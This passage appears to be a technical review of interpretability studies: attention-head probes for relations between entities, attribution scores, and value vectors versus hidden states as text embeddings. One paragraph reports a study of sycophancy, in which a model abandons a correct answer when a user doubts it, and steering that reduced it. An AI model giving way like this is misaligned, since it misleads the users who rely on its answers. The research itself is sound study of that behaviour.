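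A linear probe on separate contributions can reproduce any linear probe on their sum by giving every head the same weights:

w · Σ_h c_h = Σ_h w · c_h

The reverse is not true in general, but how much information is lost in the sum depends on the output matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads' averages before that matrix have 128 numbers each, or 4,096 in total, which is also the dimension of the residual stream. If the matrix is invertible, the block's output determines every head's average, and a probe with enough training examples could undo the mixing.

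In practice, the mixing compresses the output considerably. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the effective rank of several models' internal vectors, roughly the number of dimensions the vectors use substantially. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 per cent for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this compression to the output matrix, and suggest that the heads' subspaces overlap.

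In Qwen3-4B, the sum cannot preserve everything the heads produce. Its 32 heads also produce 4,096 numbers, but the residual stream has only 2,560 dimensions, according to Qwen's configuration file. Qwen3-4B has the largest gap between head contributions and the full attention state, although a single case can't establish the cause.

Contributions from different heads don't always interfere when added. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that heads attending to the previous token used non-overlapping subspaces, so their contributions stay distinguishable. A single head may also be too small a unit for recognising a relation. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) presents evidence that one attention operation can be spread over several heads, and this possibility also motivated the study of factual recall by Chughtai and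 colleagues. In such cases, each head's contribution would contain only part of the signal, and their sum would contain all of it.

### More coordinates to choose from

Separate heads also give the selection step many more coordinates to choose from. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Llama-3.1-8B with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a width of 4,096. If the selection covers all layers, there are 32 × 32 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 candidate coordinates in the head contributions and 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 in the full attention state. The best 3,000 are the top 0.07 per cent of the head coordinates and the top 2.3 per cent of the full-state coordinates.

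Part of the gain may therefore come from having more coordinates to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to include coordinates that lie along a useful direction. Coordinates that fit the 25 training sentences by luck do not help, because the probe has to classify new sentences. Each head's contribution contains only 128 independent numbers, and its 4,096 coordinates are different mixtures of them. An equally large set of mixtures of the full state might raise the baseline too.

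The results with one training sentence per relation show how much depends on selection. A coordinate then gets a perfect score if it ranks the right sentence first out of five, which happens by chance one time in five. About 840,000 of the head contributions' coordinates would get a perfect score even if none had anything to do with the relation, so the choice of 3,000 is close to random. In this test, head contributions in Llama-3.1-8B reached 42.75 per cent, while the full attention state reached 58.93 per cent. The order was also reversed in the other three models, but the feed-forward features showed no consistent reversal.

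When selection is little better than random, a coordinate that combines all the heads is probably a safer choice than one from a random head. With five sentences per relation, an irrelevant coordinate has only a 1 in 53,130 chance of a perfect score, so the informative heads can be identified and their advantage appears.

An appendix varies the number of selected coordinates, but only for head contributions. With five relations and 200 coordinates per relation, head contributions in Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.03 per cent, less than the full attention state scored with 3,000. With ten relations, 200 coordinates per relation were enough for 83.37 per cent, well above the full state's 72.99. Head contributions therefore don't always need thousands of coordinates to outperform the full state. The appendix doesn't vary the number of candidate coordinates, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes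 from having more to choose from.

A fairer comparison would use each head's 128 numbers before the output matrix. That would give 32 × 32 × 128 = 131,072 candidates, as many as the full attention state, and keep the heads separate.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, ran a similar control in a study that tested whether demographic groups that answer surveys differently also lie further apart in Mistral-7B's internal vectors. The study covered 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. The candidates were 1,024 heads (128 numbers each), 33 residual-stream states, and 1,024 random 128-dimensional projections of those states. Robbani selected the best candidate of each kind on one part of the data and scored it on another. For groups defined by religion and party, the correlation with the survey was 0.44 for heads, 0.17 for the residual stream and 0.18 for the projections.

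Heads clearly outperformed the projections for five of the six kinds of group. The projections were as numerous and as small as the heads, so neither number nor size explains the difference. This makes it more plausible that separating heads itself helps with recognising relations too, though the task and the model were different.

### HeadScore and TokenScore

Because the probe is linear, its decision can be divided exactly among heads and source tokens. The probe's score for relation c is

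b_c + Σ_m W_cm x_m

where x_m is one selected coordinate of one head's contribution. To explain why relation ĉ won, Popovič and Färber subtract an average of the other relations' weights from its own:

ΔW = W_ĉ − Σ_{c≠ĉ} π_c W_c

The shares π_c come from a softmax over the other relations' scores, so the highest-scoring of those relations gets the largest share. HeadScore is the sum of ΔW_m x_m over the selected coordinates of one head. Each x_m is a sum over source tokens, so grouping the same products by token gives TokenScore.

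Suppose a probe reads both coordinates of the toy head with ΔW = (0.5, 2):

| Source | Contribution | TokenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.14, 0) | −0.07 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0) | 0.20 |
| 3 | (0, 0.3) | 0.60 |
| HeadScore | (0.26, 0.3) | 0.73 |

The calculation is the same as in direct logit attribution, except that the probe's weights replace the vector for a vocabulary token. The model uses the vocabulary vector to compute its prediction, but it may contain nothing that corresponds to ΔW. Popovič and Färber stress that the two scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. The probe relies on a head with a high HeadScore, but the model may not depend on that head.

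### Why one token's share tells less

Relations were recognised far less accurately from the last token of the first entity than from whole head contributions. In the Shroff sentence, the clues to the relation are "wife" and "mother", and the name alone doesn't indicate which of a person's many relations is meant. This fits the finding by Geva and colleagues that the last position draws on the words for the relation as well as on the subject. The name's hidden state could have gathered those clues, since the whole sentence comes earlier in the prompt, but the low accuracy suggests that the heads get much of the evidence from other tokens.

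The dataset's labels may also mark the wrong token. One sentence gives "World Serpent" as another name for Jörmungandr. The dataset marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but TokenScore was highest on "Jörmungandr", though not mainly on that name's last token. In another sentence, the marked subject was "Bob Bourne", but the scores pointed to a longer phrase that included "Bourne's father". Popovič and Färber consider such mismatches a likely reason for the low accuracy.

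### Sixteen relations at once

In a harder test, the probe had to choose among all 16 relations, and the entities could appear in either order. When the object came first, only the object was blanked out, so that the model still had to recall it. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.0 for the 1B Llama model, 70.0 for the 3B, 72.1 for the 8B and 66.8 for Qwen3-4B. These averages conceal large differences between relations, as some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

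| Relation | Distinct objects in Wikidata | Average number of properties linking a pair | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 99.2 |
| Crosses | 15,572 | 1.09 | 89.6 |
| Sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76.1 |
| Child | 1,216,423 | 2.00 | 47.6 |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 40.7 |
| Part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 39.8 |

Precision was lower for relations with many possible objects and for those whose entity pairs are linked in several ways. It was higher when a relation's sentences shared more of their wording, and also when the probe needed fewer heads to reach 95 per cent of the total absolute HeadScore. Popovič and Färber suggest using this number of heads to judge a probe when labelled test data are scarce.

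With only 16 relations, these correlations can't establish a cause, especially because the predictors are correlated with each other. The four hardest relations, "mother", "child", "spouse" and "part of", all have hundreds of thousands of possible objects, multiple links and little shared wording. Popovič and Färber suggest that several relations between the same two entities may overlap in the residual stream. A simpler possible explanation is that family relations tend to occur in the same sentences. The Shroff sentence, for example, contains "wife" and "mother", but the correct label is "child".

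### Does the probe rely on telltale words?

In a sentence about a bridge over a river, TokenScore was high on "crosses", which expresses the relation, but also on "bridge", which only tends to appear with it. Popovič and Färber therefore tested how far the probes rely on characteristic words. They used TF-IDF, a standard measure that favours words frequent in some texts and rare in others, to compute how typical each token was of each relation in each test's training sentences. They then compared these values with TokenScore for the relation the probe had chosen.

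The average rank correlation was only 0.10 to 0.12. Between 5.3 and 7.7 per cent of the probe's errors showed strong agreement, meaning a correlation of at least 0.30 and at least half of the positive TokenScore on typical words. They conclude that the probe relies partly, but not mainly, on such cues.

The test doesn't rule out a larger role for typical words. They received 48 to 49 per cent of the positive TokenScore, which is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tokens they make up. The count of strong agreement covers only errors, although a reliable cue would mostly produce correct answers. Five sentences also give a sparse word list, which could include "crosses" but miss "spans". Training a classifier only on the words in the same few sentences would show more directly how well words alone identify a relation.

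### Readable information may go unused

A probe can also succeed by detecting a feature that is merely correlated with the relation, a problem that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises for probes in general. For example, sentences about constellations are about stars, so a probe that recognised the topic would score well without detecting the relation. The probe often confuses or otherwise misclassifies family relations, which share a topic.

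Even when a probe detects the right property, the model may not use it. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) says this of its own probes and notes that only interventions on the model's states could show use. Robbani found one head whose geometry matched the survey data for all six kinds of group. But copying that head's activations from one group's prompt into another's did not reliably move the model's answers towards those of the first group for any of the three kinds tested. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the answers by less than 2 per cent of their error.

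Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to detect when a model abandons a correct answer because the user doubts it. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the full residual stream reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, so a good probe does not always require separating the heads. They then shifted the model's activations along the probes' directions to make it keep its correct answers. Shifting selected heads raised accuracy after the user's challenge from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent, while shifting the residual stream raised it only to 46.9 per cent. Shifting the feed-forward blocks lowered it to 39.6 per cent, even though probes there had reached 97.3 per cent accuracy.

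*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* tested the neurons it had selected for a relation by switching them off, which made the models worse at facts involving that relation. An equivalent test for Popovič and Färber's probes would disable the heads with the highest HeadScores and check whether the model still names the right second entity.

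## Value vectors and hidden states as representations of meaning

Linear probes can identify relations from head contributions, but they need labelled examples. Search engines and similar programs instead turn each text into a single vector, called a text embedding, and treat two texts as similar in meaning if their embeddings have a high cosine similarity. Developers usually build these embeddings from hidden states. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, built them from value vectors and got much better results without any training.

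### A value vector adds no information

The value vector v_j = x_j W_V is a linear projection of x_j, the normalised hidden state at the same position and layer, so anyone with that hidden state and the model's weights can calculate it. In six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*) recomputed the value vectors from hidden states instead of storing them and got exactly the same numbers.

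The normalised hidden state can't always be recovered from the value vectors. In Qwen3-8B, several heads share each value vector, and a layer's value matrices turn 4,096 numbers into 1,024. At least 3,072 dimensions of the normalised state therefore have no effect on the value vectors. LLaMA-2 7B doesn't share value vectors between heads, so each layer has 4,096 value numbers per position, which may preserve everything in the normalised state.

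Value vectors can still be easier to compare. Take two hidden states, (10, 1) and (10, −1), that differ only in the second entry. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If a value matrix divides the first entry by 20 and keeps the second, they become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine similarity of −0.6. The matrix is invertible, so no information has been gained or lost, but the difference is now obvious. In general, the dot product of two value vectors is

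v · v′ = x W_V W_Vᵀ x′ᵀ

Comparing value vectors therefore amounts to comparing normalised hidden states after stretching some directions and shrinking others.

### What hidden states contain besides meaning

Hidden states contain far more information than is needed to compare meanings. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts give different hidden states. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models, and wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from its hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the reconstruction has only one right answer, which is hard to compute efficiently. Since the hidden states determine the whole text, and therefore its meaning, the useful question is how easily a simple comparison can pick out that meaning.

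Hidden states encode the identity of the token at each position as well as meaning. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states stayed close to their own input embeddings up to layer 4, though recovering most tokens from the last layer required a learned map. Cosine similarity identified tokens better than Euclidean distance did, which suggests that token identity lies mainly in a vector's direction. Using cosine similarity to compare the meanings of embeddings will therefore pick up token identity too.

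Token identity also affects the similarity of hidden states in current models. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared hidden states from texts that end in the same token with those from texts that end in different tokens. In the first layer measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B, it found that 36.4 per cent of the same-token alternatives remained close competitors to the correct match, compared with 5.8 per cent of the others.

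The model also uses late hidden states to predict the next token. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, that both end in "done". Just before that word, the model predicts much the same continuation for both, so training can make the two final hidden states similar even though the sentences mean different things.

As in BERT, hidden states in other models tend to point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.997 between randomly chosen GPT-2 vectors. Whitening, which subtracts the mean and evens out the variance in all directions, brought the average close to zero. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few outlier dimensions, with high variance and means far from zero, can dominate cosine similarity. Subtracting the mean may remove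 much of this problem. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), which subtracted it, the largest dimension held only about 9 per cent of the variance on average.

The first token causes a more extreme distortion. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of the first token's hidden state grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B this enlarged state is nearly the same for every text. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that other tokens' hidden states gradually turn towards it in Llama models.

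A single token with a very long hidden state can dominate an average over tokens and hide differences between texts. Suppose two texts have 50 tokens each and share the same first hidden state, which has length 1,000. The other 49 hidden states in each text have length 1 and point in a single direction, which is perpendicular to the first hidden state and to the corresponding direction in the other text. The two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.998, although 49 of the 50 hidden states in one text are perpendicular to those in the other. Value vectors largely avoid this problem because normalisation reduces the differences in length and attention sinks have short value vectors.

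### Matching two halves of a text

Zhang and colleagues start from truth-conditional semantics, which defines a sentence's meaning by the situations in which it is true. A model can't list those situations, so the researchers use the sentence's likely continuations instead. They argue that value vectors should capture these continuations better than hidden states do.

The architecture partly supports this argument, because later positions can access a text only through its keys and values, and the hidden states after the last layer never reach another position. But it is a strong assumption that continuations stand for truth conditions, since style and genre also affect how a text continues.

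To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues split long texts from LongBench v2 in two at a random point in the middle half. For each layer, they averaged the value vectors of each part over its tokens, and did the same with the hidden states. They then checked how often the second part of a text was among the 1, 5 or 10 closest matches to its first part.

Value vectors improved steadily with depth. Hidden states did better than value vectors only in the earliest layers, then declined rapidly and recovered only partly near the end. The enlarged first token could explain this decline and partial recovery, because it appears after the early layers and shrinks again in the last ones. A vector can also do well on the test by capturing a document's topic or vocabulary, without representing in detail what the text says.

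A classifier trained on hidden states was 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting the next token than one trained on value vectors. Zhang and colleagues also tested predictions of tokens further ahead, where value vectors beat hidden states by 10 to 15 points on a ranking score. That comparison may favour value vectors because, by the formula given, they are weighted using a query at the later position. This query could draw on the continuation itself, whereas the final hidden state of the first part could not.

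### Scores on 14 tasks

The main comparison covers 14 tasks in clustering, retrieval, sentence similarity, classification and reranking. Zhang and colleagues averaged the value vectors over all tokens and over layers that had done well on separate data, layers 20 to 27 in LLaMA-2 7B and five late layers in Qwen3-8B. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| Text embedding | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen3-8B |
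|---|---|---|
| Value vectors, selected layers | 52.25 | 51.59 |
| Hidden states, same layers | 33.14 | 32.93 |
| Hidden states, last layer, weighted average | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| Last token's hidden state, last layer | 33.05 | 23.93 |
| Last token's hidden state, with a prompt | 43.55 | 41.77 |
| Eight different prompts combined | 50.83 | 52.72 |

The prompt in the fifth row is an instruction to express the sentence's meaning in one word, which encourages the model to gather the meaning at the last position. Only the eight-prompt method is competitive with averaged value vectors, and it requires running the model eight times.

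With all the layers of LLaMA-2, value vectors scored 50.07 and hidden states 31.25, so choosing the layers to suit value vectors doesn't explain the gap. The choice of baseline matters more. The weighted average in the third row gives later tokens more weight and uses the last layer, where the first token is less dominant. This average cuts the gap for LLaMA-2 from 19 points to 12, but it does worse than the plain average for Qwen3-8B.

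The results for individual tasks suggest that much of the gap arises because averaging hidden states fails on some tasks. On SciFact, a retrieval task, LLaMA-2's hidden states scored 0.26 and its value vectors scored 54.58. On NFCorpus, the scores were 1.52 and 25.89. But on ArguAna, another retrieval task, hidden states did slightly better, with 47.51 against 45.76.

Text length may account for this contrast. If a very long first state of length M dominates the average, and s is the sum of the other states, at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between a query q and a document d is roughly

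1 − ‖s_q − s_d‖² / (2M²)

A short query has a small sum, so it will tend to match short documents whatever they are about. SciFact and NFCorpus have short queries, whereas ArguAna's queries are whole arguments, about as long as the texts they should retrieve. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Would rescaled hidden states do as well?

The average value vector in a layer is the average normalised hidden state multiplied by the value matrix:

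(1/N) Σ_n x_n W_V = ((1/N) Σ_n x_n) W_V

Within a layer, only two steps separate the two kinds of embedding. The model normalises each token's state and then applies W_V. A fair test would average the normalised states without applying W_V, but Zhang and colleagues did not include this test.

The closest evidence comes from queries and keys, which the model computes from the same normalised states as value vectors. In LLaMA-2, averaged queries scored 37.10 and averaged keys 37.08, compared with 50.94 for value vectors from the deeper half of the layers. Applying a learned matrix to normalised states therefore doesn't always produce a good score. The normalised states themselves could still score well, because the query and key matrices may discard information that the states contain. LLaMA-2 also rotates queries and keys according to their position. If Zhang and colleagues recorded them after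 this rotation, averaging would have lost some of their information.

Other work suggests why the value matrix might suit this purpose better than the key matrix. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the key matrices of different heads in a layer come to use overlapping parts of the hidden state, while the value matrices use almost separate parts. Predicting half of Llama-3.1-8B's key heads instead of computing them lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 1.97 points, compared with 4.30 points for value heads. A layer's keys therefore seem more redundant than its values.

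Value matrices may also give more weight to informative words. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much information each of 800 words carries by measuring how far the word shifts a model's answers to 150 questions. The hidden states of more informative words had larger projections onto the directions that the heads' value and output matrices amplify most. If the same holds for the value matrix alone, a plain average of value vectors already works like a weighted average that favours informative words. This would fit Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that rarer words have longer projected value vectors in BERT.

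Rescaling does help hidden states in other settings. In the system for matching audio clips with captions described in *Fusion Embedding* (2026), the raw caption embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.946. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, raised the share of correct matches in the top ten from 47.5 to 59.0 per cent. The gain was only 3.3 points with an input format that produced less similar embeddings before rescaling. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that full whitening, a more aggressive form of rescaling, made every tested model worse.

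Rescaling the hidden states would therefore probably narrow the gap, especially on the tasks where the raw average almost completely fails. The query and key results make it less likely that rescaling explains the whole gap, but only a direct test could show how much the value matrix adds.

### Weighting value vectors by attention

Because an attention head weights value vectors by attention, Zhang and colleagues tried an average weighted by the last token's attention as well as a plain average. In LLaMA-2, the weighted version gives the averages that the heads compute at the last position, before the output matrix is applied.

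| Value vectors weighted by the last token's attention | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 32.27 | 32.92 |
| One-word prompt | 51.98 | 45.02 |
| Forecasting prompt | 54.69 | 45.66 |
| Forecasting prompt, after the output matrix | 54.98 | 56.84 |

Without a prompt, LLaMA-2 scores 20 points lower with a weighted average of the value vectors than with a plain average of the same vectors, which puts it about level with the last token's hidden state. Predicting the next token doesn't require a summary of the sentence, so the last token's attention heads don't gather one. The problem may be worse for longer texts, since *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that last-token embeddings deteriorate sharply as length increases.

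This result limits what we can infer about information flow from the success of averaged value vectors. The average describes what the tokens make available to any later position, whereas source contributions describe what one target position receives, which can be a poor summary of the text.

A suitable prompt changes the information needed at the last position. The forecasting prompt asks the model to predict the tokens that follow the sentence and sum them up in one word. The table's last row combines this prompt with the attention block's output at the last position, which is the sum of all the source contributions there. It scores 56.84 for Qwen3-8B, the highest score Zhang and colleagues achieved without training.

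They attribute the improvement over the third row to the output matrix. For LLaMA-2, where that matrix is the only difference, the gain is just 0.29 points. For Qwen3-8B, the gain is more than 11 points, but the matrix is not the only difference. Several of Qwen's query heads share each value vector, and the version without the matrix averages their attention weights. The version with the matrix keeps each head's own weights and has four times as many dimensions. The large gain could therefore come from the matrix, the separate weights or the extra dimensions.

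Including the output matrix W_O does have a clear theoretical advantage. Scale is divided arbitrarily between W_V and W_O, so leaving out W_O could let one layer dominate an average over several layers.

### Training narrows the gap

If hidden states already contain the information, training should be able to bring it out. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on about a million examples so that related texts got similar embeddings. They trained one version of each model with value vectors and another with averaged hidden states from the last layer.

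Value vectors then scored 62.14 in LLaMA-2, against 61.28 for hidden states. In Qwen3-8B, hidden states scored higher, with 61.42 against 60.79, though the value vectors had only a quarter as many dimensions. Zhang and colleagues also took value vectors from existing embedding models that had been trained through their hidden states. These value vectors scored about two points lower than the models' own embeddings, for example 70.89 against 72.97 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

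Value vectors therefore have a large advantage only in models not trained to produce embeddings. This fits the information limit, since fine-tuning can rearrange hidden states so that simple averaging and cosine similarity capture the meaning.

### Word analogies through selected heads

A study of single words separates the effect of the matrices more cleanly. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether analogies work as vector arithmetic in Llama-2-7b. If the difference between Athens and Greece is the same as the difference between Beijing and China, then

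Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing

They put each word after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to" and recorded the hidden state at the word's last token. An analogy counted as correct if the right word was closer to the resulting vector than any other word in the task.

Earlier work had identified heads that copy a word's meaning, called concept heads, and others that copy its exact tokens, called token heads. Feucht and colleagues added up the products of the value and output matrices for the top 80 concept heads:

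L = Σ_h W_V^h W_O^h

They multiplied each hidden state by this matrix, which they call a concept lens, before doing the arithmetic. Accuracy was 80 per cent with the lens and 47 per cent with raw hidden states. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model was with five examples in its prompt.

The lens uses no attention weights and combines heads from different layers, so its result isn't a source contribution from any actual run. But the raw and transformed vectors come from the same position and layer, so comparing them tests what the matrices do better than the sentence embeddings can. Since multiplying by a matrix cannot add information, the lens must help by reducing whatever interferes with the comparison.

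The properties of a word that value and output matrices reveal also depend on which heads are used. For most of the 14 tasks in the original set of analogies, either the concept lens or a similar token lens did better than the sum over all the model's heads. Concept heads worked best for relations of meaning, such as capitals or family relations, while token heads worked best for changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

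Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest of the lens's 4,096 dimensions without reducing accuracy, so only part of the transformed space seems necessary. But the method did worse on some tasks that seem simpler than capitals, such as present participles, where the nearest neighbour was often one of the words in the original sum. Many relations don't form parallelograms. Feucht and colleagues did not compare the lens with standardised hidden states, so rescaling alone might produce some of the gain.

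### Deep value vectors without context

In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about concluding from these results that deep value vectors are good representations because they carry a lot of context. They trained models in which some layers compute value vectors from the token's original embedding instead of its current hidden state. In those layers, a word has the same value vector in every text, while queries and keys still depend on context.

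In a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, making this change in the last four layers lowered the prediction error from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte. Adding back the ordinary, context-dependent value vectors gave the same 0.845. Extending the change to all 12 layers, so that each reused the first layer's value vectors, raised the error to 0.872.

He and colleagues then replaced the calculation of value vectors in the last third of the layers with learned tables. Each layer's table stores one value vector per token. A model with 780 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, did better with these tables than with standard attention on 16 of 21 benchmarks. They have not tested larger models.

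In such a model, context affects what a deep head passes on only through the attention weights. A head would read the same vector from "bank" in a text about rivers as in one about money, and only the weight on that vector could differ. This would remove one limit on interpreting source contributions in those layers, since the vector from a position would depend only on the token there and not on earlier words mixed into it.

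The finding shows that a deep layer can work well without context in its value vectors, so an analyst can't assume that a large contribution from a deep layer carries context. It doesn't show that deep value vectors in ordinary models are free of context, because He and colleagues trained their models to work without it, and earlier layers could learn to compensate. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that drew facts about an athlete from tokens after the name, so its value vectors must have carried context.

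The same doubt applies to the sentence embeddings. Zhang and colleagues mostly selected layers in the last third of LLaMA-2. If value vectors in those layers depended only on the token, their average would ignore word order, and "dog bites man" would get the same embedding as "man bites dog". Such an average could still do well at finding documents on the same topic.

Value vectors from between 50 and 85 per cent of LLaMA-2's depth scored 51.81, higher than the 42.40 for those from the first fifth of its layers. The improvement could come from context or from deeper value matrices that pick out more useful properties of individual words. To separate these explanations, researchers could run each word through the model on its own, average the resulting value vectors, and see how much of the score remains.
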